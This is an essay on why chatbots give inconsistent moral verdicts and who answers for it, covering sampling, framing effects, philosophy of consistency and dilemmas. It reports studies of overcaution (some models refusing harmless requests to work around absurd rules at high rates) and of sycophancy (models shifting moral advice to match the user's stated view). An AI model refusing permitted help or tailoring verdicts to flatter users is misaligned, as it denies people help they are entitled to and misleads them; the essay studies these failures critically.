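# Why inconsistent moral answers from language models matter and who is responsible for them

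## What moral inconsistency in a chatbot is and who shapes its answers

A chatbot is morally inconsistent when it gives different moral verdicts on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. A verdict is the final moral answer, such as "do it", "do not do it" or "you were at fault". These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text, and people now ask them about marriages, debts and colleagues. Researchers have measured the inconsistency for several years. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters, and nobody has settled which of the companies and people behind an answer should account for it.

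On a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, a man wrote that his girlfriend of three years often drinks caffeine and then suffers debilitating anxiety. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it. This upset her because she felt judged and felt she could no longer come to him if she became anxious. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave this post to four models from 2024–25, and three answered that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left the events unchanged. Three of the four models now blamed him, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, called him "paternalistic".

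The tea, the nudge and the quarrel are the same in both versions, so this is close to a plain contradiction. The new sentence does add a little information, that the man does not doubt himself, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow that a model might reasonably respond to such a cue. But he wanted to know whether he had done wrong in the kitchen, and how sure he feels afterwards is weak evidence about that.

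### How an answer comes about

A language model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Suppose that when the model reaches its verdict, it gives probability *p* to "you were at fault" and 1 − *p* to "no one was". Two runs on identical text then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 9.5% at *p* = 0.95 and 48% at *p* = 0.6. This calculation is simplified, because a model often writes a paragraph or a long stretch of reasoning before the verdict, and each drawn word affects what follows. Still, a chatbot that sounds decisive in a single answer may have been almost as likely to give the opposite verdict.

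Engineers can turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the machine works from left to right, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, after which the answers diverge. In principle, then, strangers' unrelated requests can change the moral advice that someone receives.

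Three things set the probabilities from which a model's answer is randomly drawn. The first is training, which fixes the billions of numbers that turn text into probabilities. Some of the moral content in training is deliberate. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants them to have. The programmer Simon Willison put its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison (2026), *Claude's new constitution*).

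A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Much of it covers routine matters such as formatting. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a line from the Opus 4.5 prompt about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a person has asked for minimal formatting. Companies can change these instructions quickly, and while Anthropic shares its own, other laboratories keep theirs private. Where an instruction is placed can also affect a model's answers. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their judging instructions from the user's message into the system prompt, a fair number of verdicts changed.

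The user is the last influence on the answer, through the facts they give, the order they give them in, their tone and any opinion they let slip.

### Kinds of inconsistency

A model should sometimes change its moral verdict. In an example from *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a person should normally keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not if she learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency. Tennant and colleagues call a model morally robust when it keeps reaching acceptable verdicts for appropriate reasons across time and contexts. Such a model takes the child's emergency into account but ignores small talk, the user's identity and the order of the arguments. A model that never changed its verdict would not be robust, nor would one that changed it for no reason. Tennant and colleagues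 compare a contradiction to a pupil's answering that 3 + 1 is 4 and that 1 + 3 is 5, where an examiner can see that something has gone wrong without inspecting the working. Unlike sums, many dilemmas have two defensible answers, so a flip in those cases does not prove either verdict wrong, though it does suggest that something other than the case decided it.

The simplest kind of inconsistency occurs when a model gives different verdicts on exactly the same text. The rate at which this happens is the model's noise floor, and researchers need that figure before they can interpret any other. The usual measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change that should not matter. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor may be due to chance alone. Because a repeated prompt contains no new facts, the only defence for a different verdict is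 that the case was a toss-up to begin with.

Researchers have studied inconsistency under rewording the longest. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, generated five paraphrases of each moral question, collected a model's answers, and compared the general rule behind each answer ("you should give money to the poor"). This is a stricter test than comparing verdicts, since a model can reach the same verdict twice by incompatible rules. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested consistency across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. To their surprise, large models were about as consistent as the human participants who took the same survey. Models did worse with other rewordings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in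 AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models' answers, unlike people's, depended on whether "yes" or "no" endorsed an action.

A rewording can also add a new fact, in which case a different verdict may be correct. Moore and colleagues checked their English paraphrases by hand and removed three that had changed the meaning.

A model may also give different moral advice to users with opposite opinions because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of judging the case. Tennant and colleagues tested for this with moral dilemmas, including one in which a charity organiser on a small budget finds that the cheap supplies in a shop come from sweatshops. They fixed the model's first reply as a question about what the user thought, then had the simulated user favour the purchase in one version and oppose it in the other. If the final advice changes to match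 the user's opinion, the model is relying on that opinion where it should rely on the facts. They also examined the model's reasons, and use the term moral deliberative sycophancy for cases where the justification changes too. This is harder to notice within one conversation, because each user gets a respectable argument.

Users don't have to state an opinion outright to influence a chatbot's answer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found that the perspective a question implied mattered more than its grammatical form, and that the gap between opposing perspectives widened as the conversation went on. But two partners describing the same quarrel usually report different facts, so a chatbot that hears only one side at a time may be right to answer them differently. Sensitivity to the user's stance is also not always flattery. The man with the Earl Grey, for example, declared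 himself innocent and was blamed for it.

The same model can also give different verdicts in two companies' products, or before and after an update. Further training can make a model consistent on one subject and inconsistent on another. Moore and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia. The version without the final rounds of training did not show this contrast. Some variation between products is legitimate. A homework app for children may decline to judge an affair that a counselling app would discuss, and declining to judge does not contradict a verdict. Models from different developers can also disagree without either contradicting itself. In the charity case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro recommended buying only the essentials, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a user had leaned towards buying, recommended going ahead.

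Finally, a model can endorse a principle and then give a verdict that breaks it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by a philosophy research group, reports that Nunes and colleagues (2024) found "moral hypocrisy" in two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably steady within any one moral questionnaire, but the abstract values it endorsed did not match its judgments of concrete situations. *Virtue Semantics* studies this gap by estimating how much weight a model gives to virtues such as honesty, using several methods that ought to agree, and then checking whether the weights predict what the model chooses when virtues conflict. Every model tested showed some disagreement between the methods. A mismatch between principle and verdict can be innocent, because principles have exceptions. A model that praises honesty but approves of lying to a murderer has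 not contradicted itself, provided that it would approve of the same lie whenever the circumstances were the same.

A model can improve on one of these kinds of inconsistency while getting worse on another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for arguing its way to moral verdicts. Its verdicts became steadier when the presentation changed, but it also became more likely to accept whatever framing the user supplied. A company that advertises a more consistent chatbot therefore has to specify which kind of consistency it means.

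### Developer, deployer and user

Anthropic describes three parties whose interests and instructions Claude has to balance: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its API (which lets other companies' software send text to the model), and the end users. These parties are more commonly called the developer, deployer and user. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and the user talks to the product and may act on its answer. EU law also uses the term provider for the party that markets a model or system under its own name.

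A small firm might sell a family-advice app that runs on Claude. The firm wrote the system prompt ("be warm, and support the user's point of view"), designed the screen and chose which version of the model to pay for, but it did no training. A man asks the app whether he may stop repaying a loan from his brother, who has started to earn well, and the app answers that he may. The brother describes the same loan from his side, and the app answers that the repayments must continue. The first man stops paying, and the brother misses his rent. Anthropic is the developer, the firm is the deployer, and both brothers are users, though only one acted on the advice and the other was harmed.

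A company can also be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is when it offers Claude to the public in its own app.

Developers, deployers and end-users all help shape a chatbot's answers. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that it may become unclear how to attribute responsibility among them, and adds that a chatbot's human manner tempts people to defer to it as they would to a colleague. Part of the uncertainty arises because "responsibility" can mean at least five different things.

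| Sense | What it picks out | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whoever helped to bring the outcome about | The firm's instruction to support the user made the convenient answer more probable. |
| Blameworthiness | Whoever did wrong without an excuse | The firm's managers had seen the app side with whoever was asking, and sold it as impartial. |
| Answerability | The party whom others can rightly ask to explain and justify the outcome | The firm owes the brothers an account of the two answers, even if it took every reasonable care. |
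| Forward-looking duty | Whoever has to act from now on | Anthropic, on learning of the problem, should test for it before the next release. |
| Liability | Whoever has a legal duty to compensate for the harm | A court orders the firm to cover the rent under a rule that does not ask about blame. |

These senses of responsibility can apply to different parties. The man who stopped paying helped cause the missed rent and perhaps deserves some blame for it, since he could have talked to his brother first. But nobody would ask him to explain why the app gave two answers. A law might make the firm pay even if its staff did nothing wrong.

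### What people disagree about

The first dispute is whether moral inconsistency wrongs or harms anyone. These are separate charges, since an app that favours whichever brother is typing might treat one of them unfairly even if he never acts on the answer and loses nothing. A good deal of moral philosophy counts against inconsistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) points out that the main traditions all presuppose consistency in some form: duty-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone alike, consequentialism requires stable preferences between outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character. By contrast, *Position*, a paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that departing from each is sometimes justified and even desirable, so long as the reasons are recognisable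 and transparent.

The second dispute is how to divide responsibility, in each of its senses, among developers, deployers and users. Developers shape the model everyone else relies on but rarely see the conversation. Deployers know what their product is for but may know little about the underlying model. Users choose the words and decide what to do with the answer, but they usually can't know that a different phrasing would have produced a different answer. Some philosophers suspect that such arrangements can create a responsibility gap, in which a harm occurs but no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility for it. Others think that many parties are responsible and that the difficulty is getting any of them to answer for the harm.

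## The view that users are owed consistent moral answers

Some people think that a company offering moral advice owes its users the same verdict on the same case. The word "owes" implies that a user who gets an arbitrary verdict has a complaint against someone and has not simply been unlucky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, people demand justice but beg for charity, and an agent who withholds what is due to someone wrongs that person. Several arguments support the view that users are owed consistent answers, but some of them show only the weaker claim that an inconsistent answer is a poor one.

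### Like cases

The oldest argument goes back to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he traces quarrels and complaints to equals receiving unequal shares or unequals receiving equal ones. Justice for him is a proportion between two people and two shares, so a chatbot that told everyone "no one was at fault" would fail his test as surely as one that judged identical cases differently. However, Aristotle was thinking of goods that someone hands out, and a verdict is not a share of anything, since a sound answer to one user leaves no less for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes justice more broadly, as "the opposite of arbitrariness" and as requiring the same treatment for relevantly similar cases, which could cover an advice app as well as a court.

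R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British moral philosopher, treated the idea as a matter of logic and called it universalizability. According to Gale's *Hare's Error*, Hare held that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that they are identical in every respect that can be described without naming individuals. This allows exceptions, since "never kill people except in self-defence" is as universal as "never kill people", only more specific.

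The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out Hare's own example about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can decide to imprison A without contradicting himself, but if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison him. The family-advice app's inconsistency is plainer, since it both approved and condemned the same missed repayments on a single loan.

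The argument starts from the premise that a reason supporting a verdict in one case supports it wherever the same reason holds. Two wordings of one case contain the same reasons, so if a chatbot's verdict changes between them, something other than a reason decided at least one of the verdicts.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, because universalizability is a purely formal requirement. Gale points out that it even allows someone to give one party's interests extra weight, provided they do so in every relevantly similar case. A chatbot could therefore follow the rule "whoever is asking is in the right", since it mentions no particular person. The rule produces a contradiction when both brothers ask, but when only one party to each quarrel asks, there is no purely logical objection to it. A critic has to add that asking the question has no bearing on who was right. Nearly everyone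 would accept that, but it is harder to be sure that a narrator's tone or self-doubt is also irrelevant.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman doubt that treating like cases differently in itself wrongs anyone. Writing about automated hiring and lending, they argue that people are alike only relative to a purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for a widget factory's purposes, but not for a men's basketball team's. If the factory's software selects only the woman, it serves the factory less well than it could, but the factory has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman make an exception for employers who have promised to use certain criteria or invited applicants to rely on them.

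Moral advice differs from hiring here because screening software serves the employer, whereas an adviser ought to serve the person who asks. An advice app that does its job badly therefore lets down its user. A firm that sells its app as impartial has also announced a criterion, so the exception applies to it. This is a firmer basis for an obligation to users than anything in Aristotle or Hare, though the obligation covers only what the firm offered. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot who has said nothing about moral advice has promised less.

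### Advice that tracks the case

Someone who asks a chatbot whether he wronged his girlfriend wants to learn about what he did, and the verdict can help only if it depends on what he did. Suppose the chatbot answers "you were at fault" 80% of the time when the user was at fault and 20% of the time when he was not. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance he was at fault should raise that to 80% on hearing this verdict. Now suppose that in half of all cases the verdict depends only on how the question is worded, and is equally likely to go either way whether or not he was at fault. The two rates become 65% and 35%, and the same verdict should raise his estimate only to 65%. If wording decided every case this way, his estimate should stay at 50% whatever the answer.

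The more inconsistent a chatbot's answers are, therefore, the less useful its advice is. Consistent advice is not necessarily good, since a chatbot that blamed everybody would also leave him at 50%. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, which defenders of moral variation deny for some dilemmas.

Users could make allowances if they knew when the wording of a question had determined the answer, but people are poor judges of advice. According to Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, people are more likely to follow advisers they see as experts, but expertise does not guarantee good advice. In experiments with a word-search game, players advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. Moral advice is even harder to judge because it feels more like fact than opinion.

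Users also cannot rely on the reasons a model gives. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' explanations shifted along with their verdicts, and concluded that the explanations rationalize a verdict rather than show how the model reached it. They also found that models sounded more confident about stories retold in the third person, and warned that presentation affects the authority of advice as well as its content. But the balance of confident over tentative words rose by less than one word in a thousand, which few readers would notice.

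The tracking argument is too strong if it means that inconsistent advice is worthless. Scientific American points out that people who seek moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and an inconsistent chatbot might still comfort someone or prompt him to think. But it could do either without giving a verdict, and if it does give one, the user will take it to be about his case.

### Unequal treatment

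Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also raise a concern about equity, that outcomes may depend on "presentation skill and interface design rather than moral substance". The premise is that people who bring the same problem to the same service have an equal claim to a sound answer. If the soundness of the answer depends on how the problem is described, people who describe their problems well get better answers. That skill depends on schooling, language and temperament, none of which entitles anyone to better advice. Aristotle noted that everyone wants shares to follow merit but that people disagree about what merit is, some naming free status, others wealth or noble birth, and others excellence. It would be odd to treat fluent writing as a merit that entitles someone to a more accurate account of a quarrel.

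A better answer here must mean a more accurate one. A man who was in the wrong and talks a chatbot into clearing him has received a worse answer, even if he prefers it. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, though, adding a line of self-defence made models blame the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often, and self-criticism also pushed verdicts towards blame. Users who have learned to describe events without defending or criticising themselves may therefore have an advantage.

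These results do not show that any group of people is treated worse. Another language model wrote the altered versions of the posts, and the researchers chose not to collect demographic information. They also accept that changing the viewpoint can affect how much intention or control a reader sees in the narrator's conduct, and that this is morally relevant. The evidence is stronger that users of different products are treated unequally. Because the placement of instructions alone can change a verdict, two people with identical stories could get opposite answers from different apps, no matter how well they wrote.

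### Arbitrariness at scale

Creel and Hellman judge arbitrary decisions differently when one system makes them for a whole sector. A manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces does limited damage, because applicants can try other managers with different quirks. If most employers use the same software, its quirks shut the same people out of job after job. Switching to rival products may not help, because their makers often train them on the same few datasets, so they pick up the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman argue that this systematic exclusion is what makes the decisions wrong. Arbitrariness matters only indirectly, because exclusion on this scale needs a justification and an arbitrary rule cannot provide one.

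Part of this also applies to moral advice. If a model gives a woman harsh verdicts because of how she naturally writes about herself, she will get them from every product built on that model, whether she asks about her marriage, her job or her father. If a friend misjudged her, she would have other people's opinions as well.

Creel and Hellman's remedy for a uniform system is to add randomness. They imagine a thousand applicants, ten of them qualified. One model finds every qualified applicant except Juan, and an equally accurate model finds every one except Alice. If all employers use the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks one of the two models at random for each decision, both have a chance. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that errs at random spreads its mistakes across its users, while one that errs consistently concentrates them on the same people. The argument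 from scale therefore supports complaints about a stable bias against certain ways of telling a story, but weakens complaints about random variation.

Creel and Hellman also say that the concern is less serious when the system affects a less important area of life, and a bad verdict on a quarrel usually does less harm than exclusion from work. Chatbots are also less uniform than the argument requires. The four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed with one another on only about 71% of verdicts on average, so a user who doubted one model's verdict could learn something by asking another model.

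### A fixed target for alignment

Inconsistency also worries people who design models because it complicates alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values. Alignment work typically assumes that developers can guide a model towards stable values. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum argue in *Incoherent by Design?* that if a model's commitments change when a question is reworded, alignment becomes "a moving target", and that developers should establish that a model is coherent before asking whether it is aligned.

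A developer might test a model on a thousand dilemmas and approve every verdict. If the verdicts depended on how the dilemmas were worded, the developer would still know little about how the model will answer users who phrase things their own way.

But it doesn't follow that coherence has to come first. Suppose each case has one right verdict, however it is worded. A model that always gave the right verdict would then be consistent, so a developer could reach consistency by training for correct verdicts. Consistency would be a necessary part of alignment, but it wouldn't have to be achieved first. It is also far from sufficient, because a model can consistently apply bad values. Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions in an experiment with three small models and four scenarios, but they did not test whether incoherent models are harder to align.

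### The comparison with human advisers

Friends, priests and advice columnists also contradict themselves, because their advice depends on how a story is told and how well they slept. Few would say that a friend wronged someone by being sterner on Monday than on Friday. Moore and colleagues found that large models were about as consistent as the people who took their survey. If people do not owe one another consistent advice, it is unclear why a company should owe it to its users.

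The like-cases argument still holds despite this comparison. Hare was writing about people, and on his account the friend who judges the same conduct differently on Friday has contradicted herself. People tolerate this, but that doesn't make either of her verdicts better founded. The comparison does cast doubt on the stronger claim that someone is *owed* consistency.

One reply appeals to scale, since a friend misleads one person and a chatbot may mislead millions. Numbers alone don't establish a difference, because a million friends who waver as often as the chatbot will give as many arbitrary verdicts between them. But a developer can reduce the errors for everyone with one round of training, whereas nobody can retrain a million friends. It is reasonable to expect more of a company that can help so many users at so little cost per person. This supports a duty to reduce inconsistency, but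 not a guarantee of consistent answers to each user.

Defenders of the view also point out that a chatbot's variation is hidden. A woman who knows that her sister dislikes her husband can discount what her sister says about him, but a chatbot's user sees one fluent answer and none of the others the model might have given. Human variation is partly hidden too, since nobody hears what a friend would have said if the story had been told differently. But people have much more practice at reading one another than at reading models, and Scientific American cites an experiment in which a chatbot's advice influenced people more than they realised. The reply works, but it supports a duty of candour, which a firm could meet by showing several answers or warning users when a case is close, without making the model more consistent.

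The last reply is that no speaker is committed to what a chatbot says. A friend caught in a contradiction has to withdraw one verdict or explain the difference. A chatbot will retract a verdict on request, but the retraction comes from the same process as the verdict and doesn't commit the model to anything in the next user's conversation, which is awkward for people who rely on its advice. Hare's contradiction requires someone who makes both judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, injustice also requires an agent, so a talented person's early death from cancer is unjust only metaphorically. An arbitrary verdict that no agent gives might likewise be bad luck rather than an injustice.

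Defenders can respond that the agent is the company. An agent can be responsible for an injustice without intending it. The encyclopedia's example is an official who negligently fails to provide a service he was supposed to provide. A firm that sells moral advice while knowing that rewording a question can reverse the advice is in a similar position. The user's complaint is then against the firm, for selling her advice that nobody was prepared to defend.

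## The view that some moral inconsistency is reasonable

A company might be able to defend giving two users different verdicts if it had a reason for the difference. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, by Stenseke and colleagues, builds on this possibility by treating consistency as a defeasible norm, one that holds by default but can be overridden by a good enough reason. In their view, a model may depart from the norm for a recognisable moral or contextual reason, provided that it makes the reason transparent.

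The family-advice app's opposite answers to the two brothers show why both conditions are needed. If the app explains that it sides with whoever is asking, it is transparent, but its reason has nothing to do with the loan. If only the brother who lent the money mentioned that he needs it for rent, the app had a good reason to answer him differently. But unless it gives the rent as its reason, neither brother can check or correct its answer. Transparency is also harder than it sounds, because a model can give a respectable reason that had no part in producing its answer.

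Some of this dispute is about what "moral inconsistency" means. Strictly, a change of verdict with a moral reason behind it is not inconsistent, so people who think users are owed consistency can accept it. The substantive disagreement is over which differences are morally relevant, and whether two different verdicts can both be acceptable when nothing relevant differs.

### Reasons that change with the case

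The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. He argues that the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, people usually have a reason to do something if it would give them pleasure, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure makes the act worse.

Dancy denies that someone without principles must be unpredictable. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably weighs the reasons in each case. Patty might approve of a lie on Monday and condemn a similar one on Tuesday. A tester applying the rule "lying is wrong" would mark her as inconsistent, but would be mistaken if some detail of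 Tuesday's lie made it worse.

Particularists generally accept that two cases alike in every respect deserve the same verdict, so their view does not excuse a model that changes its answer to a faithful paraphrase. It is a bigger problem for people who test models, because they have to decide which changes should not matter before they can measure a flip rate. If Dancy is right, they cannot settle this with a general rule. For example, a man's insistence that he did nothing wrong means little in a quarrel over a cup of tea, but it could be the most important detail in a quarrel about whether he ever admits a mistake.

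Critics of particularism reply that some facts always count the same way morally. For example, an animal's suffering seems to count against the action that causes it every time, even when something else outweighs it. If there are enough facts like this, testers can use them to assess whether a model's answers are consistent.

### Dilemmas with no single right answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* (2002) retells a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he regarded as evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He believed he had a duty both to fight and to stay with her. By the entry's definition, this is a genuine dilemma if he is required to do each, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

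Many philosophers have thought that a sound moral theory cannot allow such cases, and a short argument supports them. Suppose the student ought to go and ought to stay. If two separate duties imply a duty to do both, then he ought to do both. If "ought" implies "can", then he can do both. But he can't, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Opponents of dilemmas reject the assumption that he has both duties. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, instead rejected agglomeration, the principle that two separate duties imply a duty to do both.

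The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that the rules behind a dilemma need not contradict each other. She defined a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. For example, a defence lawyer has to keep clients' secrets and be candid with the court, and could always do both in a world where no client committed perjury. According to the encyclopedia, knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied.

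Williams and Marcus also argued from the guilt that remains after the choice. Whatever the student does, he will probably feel guilty about the duty he neglected, and most people would think that appropriate. But guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) finds the usual arguments for dilemmas insufficient and argues that an adequate theory must rule dilemmas out. Other opponents say that when two duties are evenly matched, a person is required only to fulfil one or the other. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves.

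The outcome of this argument makes little difference for a chatbot. If the dilemma is genuine, both "go" and "stay" leave a duty unmet. If the student only has to do one or the other, both are permissible. Either way, neither verdict is more correct than the other, so two students who receive opposite verdicts have been misled only if the chatbot presented its verdict as the only defensible choice. But a model could give every such student the same answer, that the duties are evenly matched, and describe what the student would give up with each choice. Dilemmas therefore make some variation in verdicts excusable, but they are not a reason for a model to vary.

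### Disagreement between traditions

Even researchers who want coherent models allow for differences between moral traditions. *Incoherent by Design?* treats disagreement between schools of ethics as normal and counts only contradictions within one school as faults. A strict deontologist, who judges actions by rules, may refuse to lie even if the truth causes harm. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on overall happiness, would lie to prevent the harm. A model does not contradict itself if it condemns the lie when asked for a deontological answer and approves of it when asked for a utilitarian one.

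The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, starts from John Rawls's idea that liberal democracies presuppose considerable disagreement about deep moral questions. He therefore passes any answer that is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than marking models against a list of correct verdicts. By this standard, a model could give a different acceptable answer every day and pass every time. The range could also be too narrow, since socially acceptable opinion has sometimes been wrong.

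To deal with the first problem, Lazar also asks whether a model's judgments make sense together, which he calls coherence. He and two colleagues tested this without deciding which values were correct. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with every version clearly more worth choosing than the last. A model then had to choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pairing, with the order reversed in half the runs. A coherent model should pick a statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, against 10% for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Lazar does not expect these forced choices to predict what models do in practice. Still, the test lets a model rank values in any order and penalises it only when the ranking is incoherent. Stenseke and colleagues also want evaluations to accept a plurality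 of values, and to examine the process behind an answer. They sketch a benchmark format that would allow legitimate inconsistency.

Letting verdicts vary with the user's values risks sycophancy. Suppose a woman tells the family-advice app that loyalty to relatives matters more to her than money. The app can respect that value by applying it even when it counts against her. If she owes her brother money, loyalty might require her to keep paying. An app that cites loyalty when it favours her and fairness when loyalty doesn't is only agreeing with her. Developers could test for this by keeping the stated value fixed and swapping who stands to gain.

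### Consistent and wrong

Lazar's group also found models that answered consistently because they overlooked morally relevant differences between cases. With Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, he asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would do no harm. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse, for comparison. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating but tended to help, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart, and changed their answers when the rule changed.

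A consistency score can mislead. Suppose that people ought to obey the rule in 70 of 100 cases. A model that always answers "obey" is perfectly consistent but right only 70% of the time. A second model has a 90% chance of reaching the right verdict on each run, so two runs on the same case give different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The second model is clearly the better adviser, but a benchmark that measured only consistency would rank it below the first.

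Stenseke and colleagues call benchmarks that treat moral consistency as always good misguided and potentially counterproductive. *VAL-Bench* (2025) is close to being such a benchmark. It asks a model to support opposing views on subjects such as sweatshops, then uses another language model to measure how far the two responses agree. It counts a model that argues both sides as misaligned and one that keeps to a single position as aligned. But a student preparing for a debate may want the best case for each side, and a model that writes both has not endorsed either. The test catches a problem when a user mistakes a one-sided essay for advice. Even then, a high score shows only that the model has a position, which could be a bad one.

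Queloz (2025) discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can learn from inaccurate data because true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth", while lies don't fit. If moral truths are connected in this way, removing a model's contradictions should tend to make it more accurate. Queloz questions whether the idea applies to normative subjects, and Williams would have doubted that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. If he was right, a developer who trained away every conflict in a model's moral judgments would probably remove some true judgments.

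### One answer for everyone

The worry about uniformity concerns questions on which reasonable people disagree, since giving everyone the same correct answer does no obvious harm. A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes an experiment in which four models faced tragic trade-offs, such as worker safety against environmental protection. In nearly 87% of trials all four chose the same option, consistently favouring worker safety, even though they had described the choices as difficult. In earlier research, undecided people chose roughly at random.

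If a thousand undecided people each chose for themselves, about five hundred would end up on each side. If they all followed the same model, nearly all of them would end up on one side, leaving fewer people to defend the other or find out how it works in practice. The models' agreement doesn't show that they were wrong, since worker safety may well deserve priority. Models also don't agree this closely on every subject; the four in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed much less about everyday quarrels.

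*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that the models it tested consistently endorsed fairness when asked what was right, but predicted that people would act out of loyalty. The models' own decisions followed fairness. The gap between their moral judgments and their predictions may be harmless, since people often fall short of their ideals. But some moral traditions treat loyalty to family and friends as an ideal in itself, and people who belong to them would keep hearing that they were wrong to put loyalty first.

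Larson argues in *The AI Ethics Illusion* that users may not notice the narrowing. Chatbots seem open-minded because they can explain nearly every ethical theory, but when someone asks what to say to a partner, they guide the user according to values set by their designers. Larson offers this as an observation and doesn't measure it. If he is right, developers are settling questions, with or without the authority to do so, that users may think are still open.

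Random verdicts would be a poor remedy. If a chatbot told half of its users one thing and half another, opinion would stay divided, but each user would still hear only one side. Moral debate requires people to hear the reasons against their own view, and a chatbot can provide them by giving everyone who asks the strongest case for each option.

### Sartre's student asks a chatbot

Suppose that Sartre's student could describe his situation to a chatbot and ask whether to go or stay.

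A man might ask a chatbot twice whether to leave his mother and get a different verdict because he labelled his options with letters the second time instead of numbers. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that this kind of change can happen. The label is not a reason to leave his mother, so the variation is a fault whether or not some moral inconsistency is reasonable. The same is true if the chatbot merely follows a hint about which answer he would like. Itamar Pres, one of Stenseke's co-authors, also led *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more consistency. It counts excessive reliance on the user's framing among the failures that developers miss when they judge each answer separately. Pres can consistently hold both positions because a user's framing is not a reason for a different moral verdict.

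Now the student adds that the Free French forces urgently need his skills and that a neighbour will look after his mother. On both views, the verdict may change, because these new facts bear on what he should do.

The views begin to differ if he asks the same question in the same words and gets "go" one day and "stay" the next. People who think users are owed consistency will say that no reason supported the change. Defenders of reasonable inconsistency can accept it if the case is close and he is told so on both days. Lazar raises the possibility that a model's real answer is the one it converges on over many samples. If the model output "stay" in 55 of 100 runs, the software could report the split. But the split measures the model's behavior, which may have little to do with how evenly the duties are balanced. A model sensitive to labels could split 55 to 45 on an easy case.

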